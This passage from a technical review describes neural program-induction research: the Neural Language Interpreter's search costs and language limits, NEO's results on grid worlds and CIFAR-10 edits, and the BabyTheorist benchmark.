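Local optima are still a problem. When Macfarlane and Bonnet plotted a two-dimensional version of their space, some regions led to the right pattern and others to dead ends. The Neural Language Interpreter needs random restarts on a scale that Gaunt and colleagues never tried. For the combinations, it used 8,192 starting points with 100 steps each, or about 819,000 gradient steps per task, to find programs of a few operations. Macfarlane and colleagues identify this amount of computation as the main bottleneck and suggest replacing gradient search with evolutionary or local search, although the system's performance currently depends on using the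 gradient at this stage.

They also note that the language is limited because it has no branching and no instructions with parameters. A programmer would write one "add k" instruction that works for every k, but here each k needs its own token or a chain of smaller additions. Without branching, a program also can't loop until the data run out. The shift tests lengthened the programs but kept every sequence at 20 symbols. The interpreter passes on only the current sequence, so a program that changes its input has no obvious place to keep the original if it needs it later.

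Learning the language saves some human effort, but less than the phrase "learned language" suggests. Nobody had to tell the network what a shift is, but someone still had to write the program that generated the training shifts, and the DeepCoder tasks came from running programs in a hand-built language. Learning shifts by one to five took 100,000 batches of 512 example sets, or about 51 million sets. A designer who already has a language that can generate the data could search that language directly by enumeration. Learning a language makes more sense when there are plenty of inputs and outputs but nobody knows the operations that connect them.

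### Before-and-after pictures

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEO, a system trained on single pairs of recorded pictures of a scene, one from before a change and one from after. The pairs don't come in groups that share a program, so NEO can't use the leave-one-out loss. It too learns a codebook of operations and a network that executes them. At each step it chooses an operation by comparing the current state with the target picture, and it is biased toward short programs.

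In a small grid world, an object moves up, down, left or right. In the hardest setting, NEO trained on 11 of the 24 programs of up to three moves. Only "up" appeared on its own, but NEO still recovered all four moves. On programs of four to eight moves, it inferred the program from one input-output pair and applied it correctly to a new picture 84.5% of the time.

Baek and colleagues also tested a single-vector system with gradient refinement, modelled on the Latent Program Network. On familiar programs it reproduced 99.4% of the example pairs, but its programs worked on essentially none of the new pictures. This is weak evidence against gradient search, because the encoder saw the picture it had to reproduce and could store the answer in the vector. Leaving that pair out of the encoder's input prevents this.

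Like the Neural Language Interpreter, NEO needed restrictions on its intermediate states. It turns each state into a picture and back into a state, and penalises any difference between the original state and the result. Without this penalty, it solved no tasks.

NEO searches by sampling programs rather than by taking gradient steps. On a task with chains of multiplications longer than those in training, 1,024 samples raised accuracy from about 2% to 70%. Sampling had barely helped the Neural Language Interpreter, probably because its encoder writes the whole program at once, while NEO chooses each operation after seeing the result of the previous one.

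NEO also worked on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the programs were sequences of edits such as rotating, brightening or flipping. Programs had one or two edits in training and up to four in the test. When NEO applied an inferred program to a new photograph, its average pixel error on unfamiliar combinations was 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for the single-vector systems and 0.21 to 0.27 for leaving the photograph unchanged. Although the inputs are perceptual, the task avoids the hard part of the digit sums, because NEO can apply the edits without recognising what a photograph shows, and the target picture supplies a label for every pixel. NEO's picture encoder and decoder were also pretrained.

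*Structure over Pixels* (Wyrwiński, Dobek and Krawiec, 2026) uses the word "program" more loosely. It encodes a photograph as a sequence of about 24 learned tokens, with more tokens for more complex scenes, and a learned interpreter turns the sequence into a description of the image. Each sequence describes one picture and doesn't transform inputs into outputs, and the paper calls its use of "program" deliberately thin.

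This work is still at an early stage, as a harder test from November 2026 shows. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden programs to generate pairs of 15 × 15 coloured grids. The programs get longer over eight levels, and a system must solve 80% of a level's tasks to move on. None of the systems trained in the paper got past the second level, and only NEO reached it, on grids with a single object. On grids with several objects, NEO often made the right change to the wrong object. Refining a vector by gradient steps gave no consistent improvement, because it introduced about as many errors as it corrected. The comparison did not include the Neural Language Interpreter.

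Two further experiments in *BabyTheorist* suggest what makes the task difficult. A reinforcement learner given the true operations passed all eight levels of the simplest version, so discovering the operations is a large part of the problem there. Baek and colleagues also examined cases where a model fitted the example pairs but failed on the new grid. When they gave the model the true intermediate grids and had it infer one step at a time, it solved the cases shown in the paper.
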